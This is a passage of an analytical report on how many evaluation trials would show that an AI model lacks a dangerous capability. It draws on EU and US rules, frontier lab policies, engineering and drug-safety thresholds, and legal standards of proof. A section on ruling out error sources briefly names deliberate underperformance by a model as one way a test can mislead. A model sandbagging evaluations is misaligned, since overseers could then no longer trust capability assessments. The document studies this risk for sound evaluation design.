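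The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). In that case, the Commission cannot rely on a presumption and must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A company that wants the Commission to reconsider must then wait six months and present new reasons.

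### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluations

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary code that companies can use to show how they meet their duties. In its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, signatories recognize that they will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. That phrase sounds like a demand for proof of absence.

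The phrase governs how much effort a company must put into assessing and reducing risk, though no finite number of failed trials could satisfy it if it were read literally. If a model is far too weak to pose a risk, the company might rule that risk out with a simple test and skip a more demanding one. Whether the company may release the model depends instead on whether the risk is "acceptable".

A company normally defines tiers of capability for each risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. So each signatory has to make at least four claims that its model lacks some level of capability.

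The code then makes several demands of the evidence for such claims.

| Subject | What the code asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rigor | Accurate results that others can reproduce and that carry over to real use | Confidence level, number of trials |
| Elicitation | State-of-the-art methods, at least as good as those of the relevant attackers | How to show that they are as good |
| Safety margin | An allowance for weak elicitation, later improvements and the record of similar assessments | Size of the margin |
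| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | Number of runs to complete in that time |

Only the glossary mentions sample size. It lists "large enough sample sizes" and measures of statistical significance and power among the ways a company might show that its results are accurate. If nobody has set a threshold success rate, 10 attempts that all fail could count as large enough, and so could 2,995, though the upper bound on the success rate is 26% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

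The code is stronger on elicitation. Testers must at least match the attackers in the scenario they are assessing, and must also use the kinds of tools that customers are likely to connect to the model. This fits the exception that Barnett and Thiergart allowed for misuse by people. The code also expects companies to have engineers look for software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

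The safety margin takes into account the historical accuracy of similar assessments. If a company had ruled out a capability in 20 earlier models and later found two of those judgments wrong, it could use that record to estimate how often its whole procedure wrongly clears a model. Confidence bounds don't measure this error rate because they leave out faulty setups and poor elicitation. To estimate it, a company would need to retest old models with new methods.

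The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five samples help officials understand a test, but they are a weak check on the scoring. If graders had wrongly marked 5% of the answers, five random samples would contain none of those mistakes 77% of the time.

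A company can also avoid outside testing by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The code doesn't define "negligible". If both models answer about half the questions correctly and their results are independent, testers would need about 19,000 questions per model to keep the 95% margin of error on the difference to 1 percentage point. Testing both on the same questions could reduce this number, because the models tend to get the same hard questions wrong.

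GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that the rules leave companies "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks and report the results. Companies use different methods, human comparison groups and formats, so the AI Office has trouble comparing their evaluations. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with biological tasks, and wants companies to link each capability threshold to a named response.

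Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal the choices without dictating them. The code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to explain to the AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable, what safety margin they used and what would invalidate that explanation. But a company could meet this requirement without disclosing that it stopped testing after ten runs because of a launch date.

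### American laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure and sets no confidence level or minimum number of trials. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Stricter rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess whether a model has reached them. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

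The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that writes "the model cannot do this" after five failed runs, when the upper bound on the success rate is 45%, might have to defend that sentence in court. Reporting the five runs and the bound would be safer.

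New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to the California law. The revised act, due to take effect in January 2027, also lets developers choose which statistics to use.

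The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own test plan. To judge whether the plan was strong enough to show that a capability is absent, the auditor also needs an agreed threshold rate and error rate, which the January standards could set.

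### Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

Some companies have taken on the burden of proof themselves. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the company had to show that a new model was well below certain capability thresholds. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed them. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

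Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold but, unlike with every earlier model, could not clearly rule it out. It therefore released Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and with filters for weapons-related requests.

One of the tests behind the decision shows why the result was hard to classify. Participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, and experts graded them.

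| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.5 times |

Anthropic had estimated that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk. The observed figure for Opus 4 was below 2.8. But if the margins in the table are 95% intervals, the true improvement could have been more than four times. A developer who looked only at the observed figure would therefore have cleared a model that would fail if the upper bound had to be below 2.8. Anthropic also considered other tests, and it released Sonnet 4 without the extra protections.

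The rule worked partly because Anthropic could tolerate a false alarm, which meant spending more on security and blocking some harmless questions. If failing to rule out a capability had meant canceling the release, the company would have been under much more pressure to decide that the evidence was good enough. A rule-out policy is therefore easier to keep when the response is a safeguard that the company can tolerate applying by mistake.

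In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as having "High" biological capability under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds below the level considered critical. These alerts are meant to warn that a model might reach that level before the next round of tests.

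The tests these policies rely on become less informative as models improve. When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results were also too weak to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might resolve the question, but they take so long that a more capable model may be released before they finish. Version 3.0 relies more on regular risk reports and less on fixed commitments tied to thresholds.

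A rule that applies whenever a capability can't be ruled out will eventually cover every leading model, including some that lack the capability. That is acceptable for filters on questions about pathogens. For measures that would stop a release, a company needs tests strong enough to show that a harmless model lacks the capability, or the rule will amount to a ban.

### Fields that name numbers

Other regulators and engineers have been willing to say how rare a failure must be and how sure they want to be of it.

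| Field | What someone has to show | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes drugs, 2008 | The drug raises the risk of heart attacks and similar events by less than 80% at first, then by less than 30% | About 122 events, then about 611 |
| Reactor cooling | Fewer than 5% of simulated accidents exceed a safety limit | 59 runs within the limit |
| Self-driving cars | At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles without a death |
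| Flight-control software | Less than one failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours without a failure |

#### Diabetes drugs

After evidence emerged that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone might cause heart attacks, the FDA issued guidance in December 2008 on ruling out such harm. The *risk ratio* is the rate of cardiovascular events among patients taking the new drug, divided by the rate in a comparison group. Before approval, the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for this ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that the upper end was below 1.3.

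The amount of evidence depends on the number of events, d. If equal groups have similar risks, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√d. For a 90% chance of passing when the drug is harmless, the company needs:

d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln R)²

Here R is the limit, and d is about 122 when R is 1.8 and about 611 when R is 1.3. The two limits let patients get a promising drug while the company collected five times as much evidence.

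AI uplift trials could use the same kind of limit. The interval in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues reached 2.62, so the trial would have failed the 1.8 limit.

In March 2020, the FDA proposed replacing the 2008 guidance. Large trials had not found that the newer drugs raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and some drugs had reduced it. The FDA concluded that such harm was less likely than it had feared, and it no longer thought every new drug needed a special trial to rule it out. The draft dropped the fixed limits and asked companies to study a broad group of patients for longer, with at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug. This is a good argument for reviewing any threshold for AI as results accumulate.

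The comparison with medicine fails because attackers try to get a harmful result from a model, learn from failures and share methods that work, whereas patients don't try to be harmed by a drug. A drug's formula also stays the same after the trial, while software developers keep finding ways to get more out of an existing model. And regulators can learn little about AI from the long record of harmless diabetes drugs, because each generation of models is more capable than the last.

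#### Reactor cooling

Nuclear engineers use computer simulations to predict how hot a reactor's fuel would get if the cooling system lost water. They don't know the exact values of many inputs, so they draw them at random from estimated distributions and run the simulation repeatedly. Under the "95/95" criterion, they must show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible results are within the limit. If all n runs stay within it, the requirement is:

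1 − 0.95^n ≥ 0.95, which gives n = 59

This is the same calculation as the zero-success bound, with a threshold rate of 5%. The mathematician Samuel Wilks published the underlying method in 1941. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of results. If engineers do 93 runs, they can allow one to exceed the limit.

The nuclear criterion does not justify clearing any AI model that fails 59 times, because the criterion's 5% applies only after a serious accident has already begun. If such an accident happened once in 10,000 years of operation, a 5% chance of exceeding the limit would mean one case in 200,000 years. Harm from a model that succeeds in 5% of attacks does not depend on a comparable rare event, since an attacker can start as many attacks as the budget allows.

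The nuclear engineers also draw their inputs from the conditions they expect, whereas attackers will look for the prompt that works best.

#### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock, of the research organization RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Road accidents were killing 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by this rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

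Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before they went on sale. The death rate with human drivers is a natural threshold for these cars, but there is no equivalent for how often a model may help someone build a biological weapon. Companies can also put a few cars on the road, watch for minor crashes and expand gradually, because a single accident usually kills few people. Developers can monitor a newly released model too, but they might not see clear evidence of a dangerous capability until it has caused a catastrophe.

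The comparison with cars is too pessimistic in another respect. A car takes years to cover hundreds of millions of miles, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If the task is short and software can score it, even the 58,400 trials needed for a task that users will try 1,000 times may cost less than a small study with human participants. The comparison fits better for long tasks in a laboratory or a simulated company network, which take more time to repeat.

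#### Extremely reliable software

Aircraft designers have sometimes aimed for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testing can't show that a system meets this target. By the rule of three, showing it with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single system.

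They also asked what someone with no strong prior opinion should expect after a long run without failure. The answer is that a system that has worked for some time has only about a 50% chance of working for the same time again. The equivalent for AI trials follows from treating every success rate as equally likely at the start. If a model has failed n trials, the probability that it will fail the next m as well is:

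(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 straight failures, the chance that all further attempts fail is 95% for the next 53 attempts, 50% for the next 1,000, and only 1% for the next 100,000. Testing can therefore support confidence about roughly as many future attempts as testers have made, or fewer if someone wants to be quite sure. Claims about more attempts than that need other evidence or a strong prior belief.

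Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as a careful design process, several independently written versions of the software, and mathematical proof. They thought each could help but none could close such a large gap. For example, independently written programs may share the same mistakes, so engineers can't multiply their failure rates as if the programs failed independently. Repeated elicitation campaigns have the same weakness when every team uses the same tools.

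The aircraft analogy is too strict for many AI tasks, because ordinary testing can show that a rate is below 1% or 0.1%. It is too lenient for others, because testers can't draw a representative sample of what future attackers will try, whereas engineers can at least estimate how an aircraft will fly and test the software under those conditions. Littlewood and Strigini advised against designs that depend on reliability nobody can demonstrate. A developer who can't show that a dangerous capability is rare enough can follow this advice by adding safeguards and testing those as well, so that the case for release no longer depends on the model being unable to do harm.

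## What numbers do judges and scholars attach to standards of proof?

Nuclear engineers need 59 good runs to meet the 95/95 criterion, but American judges decide disputed facts by standards with no number attached, such as "clear and convincing evidence". If a developer and a regulator went to court over whether a model lacked a capability, the judge would have to apply one of these standards to the test results. Researchers have asked hundreds of judges to express the standards as percentages, and the answers give a rough idea of how sure a court would need to be.

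### The three main standards

| Standard | What the decision-maker must believe | Where US law applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | The claim is more likely true than not | Most civil cases, such as disputes over contracts and injuries |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | Ending a parent's legal rights, fraud in many states, some medical decisions for patients who cannot decide for themselves |
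| Beyond a reasonable doubt | No doubt remains that rests on a reason | Criminal convictions |

The Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera* (2025) that preponderance is the default standard in civil cases. Sales representatives had sued a food distributor for overtime pay, and the company had to prove that they were exempt from the overtime rules. The lower courts required clear and convincing evidence, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts should require more than a preponderance only if a statute or the Constitution demands it, or in rare cases where the government takes unusually coercive action against someone. So if Congress made developers prove that their models lack a capability but named no standard, courts would probably ask only whether the capability was more likely absent than present.

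The higher standards apply where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Supreme Court stopped New York from ending parents' rights on a preponderance of the evidence. Parents whose rights are wrongly ended lose the child for good, whereas if a judge wrongly refuses to end those rights, the child stays in foster care and the state can try again later. Some scholars, such as Kaplow in *Burden of Proof*, would go further and calculate the standard from the costs and benefits of each outcome.

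"Substantial evidence" is a standard for reviewing an agency's findings, not a fourth standard of proof. An agency that decides a disputed fact after a formal hearing normally applies the preponderance standard, as the Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). If the losing side appeals, the court asks whether the record contains substantial evidence, meaning enough for a reasonable person to reach the agency's conclusion. Suppose an agency finds it 55% likely that a model has a capability. Judges who would put the probability at 40% should still uphold the finding if a reasonable person could have reached it. A developer who loses before the agency therefore can't expect a court to reweigh the test results.

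### What judges say the phrases mean

*Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) reports the first large survey, which was mailed to state and federal trial judges. The paper compares about 350 judges' answers with those of jurors and students. McCauliff sent a questionnaire to every federal judge for *Burdens of Proof* (1982), and 195 completed it. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (*Judicature*, 2016) reports a survey of 124 judges, all but three from state courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

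In *United States v. Fatico*, Weinstein (1978) published a much smaller poll, giving the percentages that the ten judges of his court attached to each standard. He had to decide whether a man convicted over stolen furs belonged to the Gambino crime family, a finding that he estimated would mean about five extra years in a high-security prison. The government relied on 17 informants whom it refused to name. Weinstein required "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence. He put this stricter version of the middle standard at above 80%, and concluded that the probability of membership was at least that high.

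| Survey | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Mahan, average | 61% | not asked | 89% |
| *Fatico*, range | 50% to 51% | 60% to 75% | 76% to 95% |
| McCauliff, average | 55.3% | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, average | 54.4% | 73.4% | 90.1% |
| *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, standard deviation | 5.4 points | 10.6 points | 7.0 points |

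The average for reasonable doubt barely changed in 40 years. The figures for preponderance are probably a little too high because the answer scales were coarse. Simon and Mahan used a scale out of ten with half-point steps, and more than half the judges chose 5.5, the first mark above the middle. The 2016 study also used steps of five percentage points, so a judge who meant "just over 50%" had to pick 50% or 55%. The *Fatico* judges gave figures as precise as 50.1%, and none went above 51%.

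Judges disagree most about "clear and convincing" evidence, the middle of the three standards. If their answers follow a bell curve, about a quarter of judges would accept a probability of 66% as meeting it, and another quarter would want more than 80%. The analyst who began undecided and saw a model fail 100 times ended up 73% sure that the capability was absent. With that evidence, a developer would win before about half of these judges.

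Phrases with less settled meanings produced even wider disagreement. "Reasonable articulable suspicion", which police need before they briefly stop someone, averaged 42.1% with a standard deviation of 22.5 points. "Probable cause", which they need for an arrest, averaged 49.7% with a standard deviation of 16.6 points. Lawyers have argued over both phrases for decades and the estimates still vary this much, so a new phrase, such as the European Commission's "manifestly calling into question", could easily mean very different things to different officials.

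Many judges equated proof beyond a reasonable doubt with certainty. Of Simon and Mahan's 347 judges, 106 put it at ten out of ten, and 21 of McCauliff's 171 put it at 100%. Weinstein pointed out that a literal 100% standard would acquit everyone, since evidence about the past is never complete.

The surveys may not predict how judges decide real cases. The law professor Barbara Underwood suspected that judges were reporting what they thought was the correct doctrine, and several of McCauliff's judges said that the kind of case mattered more than the burden of proof. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes its sample as a convenience sample, though it found almost no difference between elected and appointed judges or between long-serving and newer ones.

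At least one court has relied on such numbers, and it misread them. In *In re As.H.* (2004), a robbery victim in Washington rated her certainty about the accused as "seven or eight" out of ten, and there was no other evidence. The appeals court reversed the finding of guilt, partly because it read Simon and Mahan's survey as showing that very few judges, if any, would accept 80%. In fact, 31% of the judges in that survey had put the standard at 80% or lower. The court also treated the victim's confidence as the probability that she was right, although a confident witness can be wrong. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold".

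### What jurors make of them

Jurors hardly distinguished between the civil and criminal standards. Simon and Mahan played a recorded murder trial to 69 people on jury duty in Illinois, who then deliberated in groups and filled out a questionnaire. On average they put reasonable doubt at 79% and preponderance at 77%. Eleven would have found a defendant guilty at a probability of 50% or less. Winter (1971), in *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion*, considered jurors' disagreement with judges over preponderance important because it affects how much the rule disadvantages plaintiffs. A plaintiff who has shown a 65% probability should win, but would lose before a juror who requires 77%.

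Stating standards of proof as numbers can help jurors apply them as intended. In experiments by Kagehiro and Stanton in 1985, changing the legal wording of the standard had no effect on the verdicts of students acting as jurors. But when the instructions gave the standard as 51%, 71% or 91%, the students found against the defendant less often as the number rose, which is the effect the three standards are supposed to have.

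Asking people for a number may also make them more cautious. Half of Simon and Mahan's jurors had to estimate the probability of guilt before their first verdict, and 38% of them voted guilty, compared with 51% of those who gave a verdict straight away. The students showed the same pattern, but the groups were small enough that chance could explain it.

American courts have nevertheless avoided giving juries numbers for standards of proof, and some won't even explain the standards in words. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite federal decisions that "reasonable doubt" needs no definition, and an Illinois rule against trial judges defining it. More than 90% of the judges in Simon and Mahan's survey opposed having jurors decide cases by estimating probabilities.

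### Why a 5% significance level is not a 95% standard of proof

Significance at the 5% level sounds like 95% certainty, and plaintiffs have used this resemblance in two ways. Some argue that an expert who insists on 5% significance is demanding 95% certainty in a court that requires only 51%. Bexis (2007), on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, calls this "hogwash". Judge Jed Rakoff accepted a similar argument in litigation over the dietary supplement ephedra, and Schachtman Law's *Scientific illiteracy among the judiciary* (2012) criticizes him for it. In *Giles v. Wyeth* (2007), the plaintiff argued instead that her evidence, which had a p-value of 0.15, three times the usual limit, provided "85% certainty", easily enough for a civil case.

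*Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for federal judges, lists *Giles* among its examples of the mistake. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. A standard of proof concerns the probability that a claim is true, given the data. Kaye and Stern illustrate how different the two can be with the US Senate, where 75 of the 100 senators in 2024 were men, but the chance that a man is a senator is practically zero. A 95% confidence level also doesn't give the probability that a claim is true.

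Kaye warned against the mistake in a 1983 article, *Statistical Significance and the Burden of Persuasion*. *Apples and Oranges* (Kaye, 1987) then used an invented lawsuit to show how different the two standards are. A factory has two machines that make computer chips. Half the chips from the poor machine work, compared with 60% of those from the good one, and the poor machine makes twice as many batches. A seller must prove that a batch came from the good machine, and tests 100 chips from it. The court could use any of three rules.

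| Rule for finding that the good machine made the batch | Working chips needed | Wrong findings overall |
|---|---|---|
| Significant at the 5% level | at least 58 | 15% |
| Equal error rates for both machines | more than 55 | 16% |
| More likely than not | at least 57 | 14% |

The last rule leads to the fewest mistakes because it is the only one that accounts for how many batches each machine makes. If the poor machine made ten times as many batches as the good one, 58 working chips would still be significant at the 5% level, but the chance that the good machine had made them would be only about 25%. Some scholars favored the second rule, which leads to the most mistakes in this example, because it seemed to treat both parties equally, as the preponderance standard is meant to.

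An AI test result can also meet a standard of proof without being statistically significant, or the reverse. A hundred straight failures are not significant evidence against a 1% success rate, but they left the undecided analyst sure enough that the capability was absent to meet the preponderance standard. After 299 straight failures the result is significant, but an analyst who had been 96% sure that the model had the capability would still put the probability at 54%.

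The Supreme Court has also refused to make statistical significance a condition for taking evidence seriously. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors accused the maker of a cold remedy, Zicam, of hiding reports that users had lost their sense of smell. The company argued that it didn't have to disclose the reports because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously rejected that argument because doctors and regulators often act on evidence that isn't statistically significant. It also said that a few reports alone would not usually be enough to require disclosure. The case was about what a company must tell investors, so it doesn't settle what proves that a product causes harm. But it suggests that a developer would be unwise to withhold a model's two or three successes at dangerous tasks because they were not statistically significant.

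Kaye and Stern's guide also warns that when a study with little power finds no effect, the result is better described as inconclusive than as negative. It then calculates an upper bound on the error rate for a study that observed no errors. Firearms examiners in that study made no mistakes on 45 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns, but their true error rate on such pairs could still have been as high as 6.5%. A judge could use the same reasoning to ask how high a model's true success rate could still be after ten failures.

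### Objections to putting numbers on proof

Kaye's rule requires a prior probability, which is the source of much of the resistance to numbers in court. Laurence Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that a juror can't presume a defendant innocent and also start with a numerical probability of guilt. He also thought that numerical evidence would overwhelm other evidence. Stating a threshold such as 95%, he argued, would mean openly accepting a certain share of wrongful convictions and might lead jurors to apply a weaker standard.

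The points about innocence and conviction matter less when a regulator is judging a model, because nobody is on trial. But the regulator could easily give numbers too much weight compared with other evidence. A run of 2,995 failures gives an exact upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate, while the testers' skill at elicitation is usually not quantified, though it may matter far more.

Judge Richard Posner doubted that numbers would help jurors. In *United States v. Hall* (1988), he wrote that telling jurors to set aside unreasonable doubts is quite different from asking them whether the probability of guilt exceeds 75%, 95% or 99%. He accepted that numerical estimates help in investment, gambling and scientific research. Repeated tests of a model are more like those activities than like jury deliberations, so his objection applies less to a numerical threshold for test results.

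This objection has more force against made-up priors. The evidence scholar Risinger argues that mathematical symbols are powerful when people have defensible values to put into them, but that using them can otherwise become "an act of mystification". *Legal Standards By The Numbers* recalls that after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, the physicist Richard Feynman criticized NASA for producing absurdly low risk estimates by turning engineers' personal judgments into numbers and ignoring the historical record. A developer that declares a 1% prior probability that its model is dangerous could be doing the same. The figure would be more convincing if the developer showed how often similar models had turned out to have the capability.

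### The gatecrasher

Another objection is that a probability above 50% sometimes seems to be the wrong kind of proof. Suppose 1,000 people watched a rodeo and 499 of them paid. The organizer picks a spectator at random, sues him for the price of admission and offers no other evidence. The probability that the spectator didn't pay is 50.1%, so under the usual reading of preponderance the organizer should win. With the same evidence, the organizer would also win against every other spectator, including the 499 who paid. In a similar puzzle, a bus runs someone down, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus Company is that it operates 80% of the buses in town. Many people feel that both plaintiffs should lose.

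Kaye replies that these plaintiffs could easily have obtained better evidence, so a court may count its absence against them. The organizer could have issued ticket stubs or called a witness. If nobody could have found better evidence, Kaye thinks it is far from clear that the plaintiff should lose.

Suppose 95 of the last 100 AI models of a certain size lacked a capability, and a developer argues that its new model is therefore 95% likely to lack it too. That figure would meet most judges' threshold for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. But the developer could test the new model directly, so a regulator should be suspicious if the developer offers only the statistic.

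### Comparing explanations

Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen argue that judges and jurors compare the explanations that the two sides offer, rather than comparing probabilities with a threshold. Under this theory, known as relative plausibility, a civil plaintiff wins if the better explanation favors the plaintiff. A prosecutor wins only if there is a plausible explanation of the evidence that includes guilt and no plausible one that includes innocence.

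The theory appeals partly because thresholds give strange results when a claim has several parts. American judges usually tell juries that a plaintiff must prove each element of the claim by a preponderance. If a driver was 60% likely to have been speeding and, independently, 60% likely to have caused the injury, the plaintiff has proved both elements, though the chance that both are true is only 36%. The inability argument for a model's safety has the same weakness. A developer could have clear and convincing evidence, at 90%, for each of the argument's five assumptions and, if they are independent, still be only 59% sure that all five are true.

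Gardiner, in *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, also rejects numerical thresholds. On her account, a party meets a standard of proof by ruling out the relevant ways the claim could be wrong. If the claim is that a model lacks a capability because it failed every trial, these would include bad luck, poor prompts, faulty software, a grader that missed successes and deliberate underperformance. More trials with the same setup help rule out only bad luck. Gardiner's account is a better guide to what a test report should contain than any single percentage.

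But comparing explanations doesn't remove the need for arithmetic. After ten failures, "the model can't do it" seems a better explanation than "it succeeds a fifth of the time and was unlucky". To know whether the second is still a serious possibility, we have to calculate the chance that such a model would fail ten times in a row, which is 11%.

### Cheng's ratio

Edward Cheng's *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2013) combines the two approaches. He keeps probabilities but compares the parties' stories with each other instead of with a fixed threshold. Under the preponderance standard, the plaintiff wins if:

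probability of the plaintiff's story / probability of the defendant's story > 1

In the speeding case, the plaintiff's story has a probability of 36%. The defendant has to choose a rival story. He could say that he was speeding but didn't cause the injury (24%), that he caused it but wasn't speeding (24%), or that he did neither (16%). The plaintiff's story is more probable than any of these, so the plaintiff wins.

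Cheng's ratio also applies to the gatecrasher case. If the court starts neutral between the two stories, only evidence that is more probable under one of them can change the ratio. The organizer's count would have been practically the same whether or not this spectator had paid, so the ratio stays at one and the organizer loses.

Critics have attacked both Cheng's history of the standards and the result of his approach. Schachtman Law's *Reinventing the Burden of Proof* objects to his suggestion that lawyers casually "recharacterized" the standards as probabilities above 50% and 95%, since Cheng cites no earlier version that these replaced. In the speeding case, the driver has to pay despite a 64% chance that he isn't liable, because the probabilities of his three possible defenses aren't added together.

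In a dispute about a model, the ratio would also depend heavily on the regulator's choice of story. Suppose the developer says its model practically never succeeds, and the court starts neutral. After 100 failures, the ratio is 2.7 if the regulator says the success rate is 1%, but only 1.1 if the regulator says 0.1%. The regulator's story should therefore be that the success rate equals the threshold, which the regulator should fix before the test.

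Cheng's rule would make it too easy for a developer to win with a safety argument that rests on many assumptions. In the example with five assumptions, each story in which exactly one assumption fails has a probability of 6.6%. The developer's story, in which all five hold, has a probability of 59%. That is about nine times as probable as any of the others, so the developer would win easily under the rule. But there is a 41% chance that at least one assumption is wrong, and people could be harmed whichever one it is. A regulator should add up all the ways in which the argument could fail.

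## How could a standard of proof be turned into a number of trials?

The simplest way to turn a standard of proof into a test is to use its percentage as the confidence level. Judges put "clear and convincing" evidence at 73.4% on average, so a regulator who wanted that standard would ask for 73.4% confidence. With a threshold rate of 1% and no successes, the number of trials, n, has to satisfy:

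1 − 0.99^n ≥ required confidence

A preponderance of the evidence (50%) requires 69 trials, clear and convincing evidence requires 132, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt (90.1%) requires 231.

Developers might welcome this rule, since all three numbers are below the 299 trials that 95% confidence requires. Some judges might accept it too, because courts often treat a confidence level as the probability that a claim is true. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) cites two courts that explained a 95% interval that way, a federal court in California and Nebraska's Supreme Court.

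The law professor Neil Cohen proposed a more careful version in the 1980s, under which a party would win only if the whole confidence interval lay above the legal threshold. He wanted to stop parties from winning on too little evidence. Six heads in ten tosses and 600,000 heads in a million both suggest a 60% chance of heads, but only the million tosses give much reason to believe it. Kaye objected that a standard of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which a confidence interval doesn't measure.

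### The prior hidden in the shortcut

The shortcut does give the probability of absence under one particular prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test. With that prior, the probability that the rate is below 1% after n failures is 1 − 0.99^(n+1), which is the shortcut's formula with one extra trial.

Few people would choose this prior if they thought about it, because it gives absence only a 1% chance and gives a 50% chance that the model succeeds more than half the time. The shortcut can overcome that 1% starting probability in 132 trials only because most of the success rates that count as "present" are high, and a few failures make those very unlikely. Ten failures raise the probability of absence from 1% to about 10%.

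Other priors are also meant to represent ignorance. One of them, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, and an analyst using it would need only 62 failures to be 73.4% sure of absence. Winkler and colleagues found the same problem in medicine. If 20 patients have taken a drug without a reaction, supposedly neutral priors can put the upper limit on the risk anywhere from almost zero to 13.3%. An analyst who wants a neutral prior therefore still has to choose one, and the choice affects the result.

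### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

A better method states the prior openly and works with odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, gives the rule for updating them:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

In his example, there is a 25% chance of snow on January 1, so the odds are 1 to 3. If new weather data are three times as likely to appear before a snowy day as before a dry one, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds then rise to 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance of snow.

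For an AI model, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the capability is present, divided by its probability if the capability is absent. Suppose a regulator considers only two possibilities, a success rate of 1% and a success rate of zero. A failure has a 99% chance of happening in one case and is certain in the other, so each failure multiplies the odds of presence by 0.99. After n failures:

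odds of presence = prior odds × 0.99^n

To be 73.4% sure that the model lacks the capability, the regulator needs the odds that it has the capability to be no higher than 0.266/0.734, or about 0.362. If the odds start out even, this takes 101 failed trials.

| Standard | Shortcut | Presence 10% likely at first | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance (over 50%) | 69 | 0 | 1 | 219 |
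| Clear and convincing (73.4%) | 132 | 0 | 101 | 320 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt (90.1%) | 231 | 2 | 220 | 439 |

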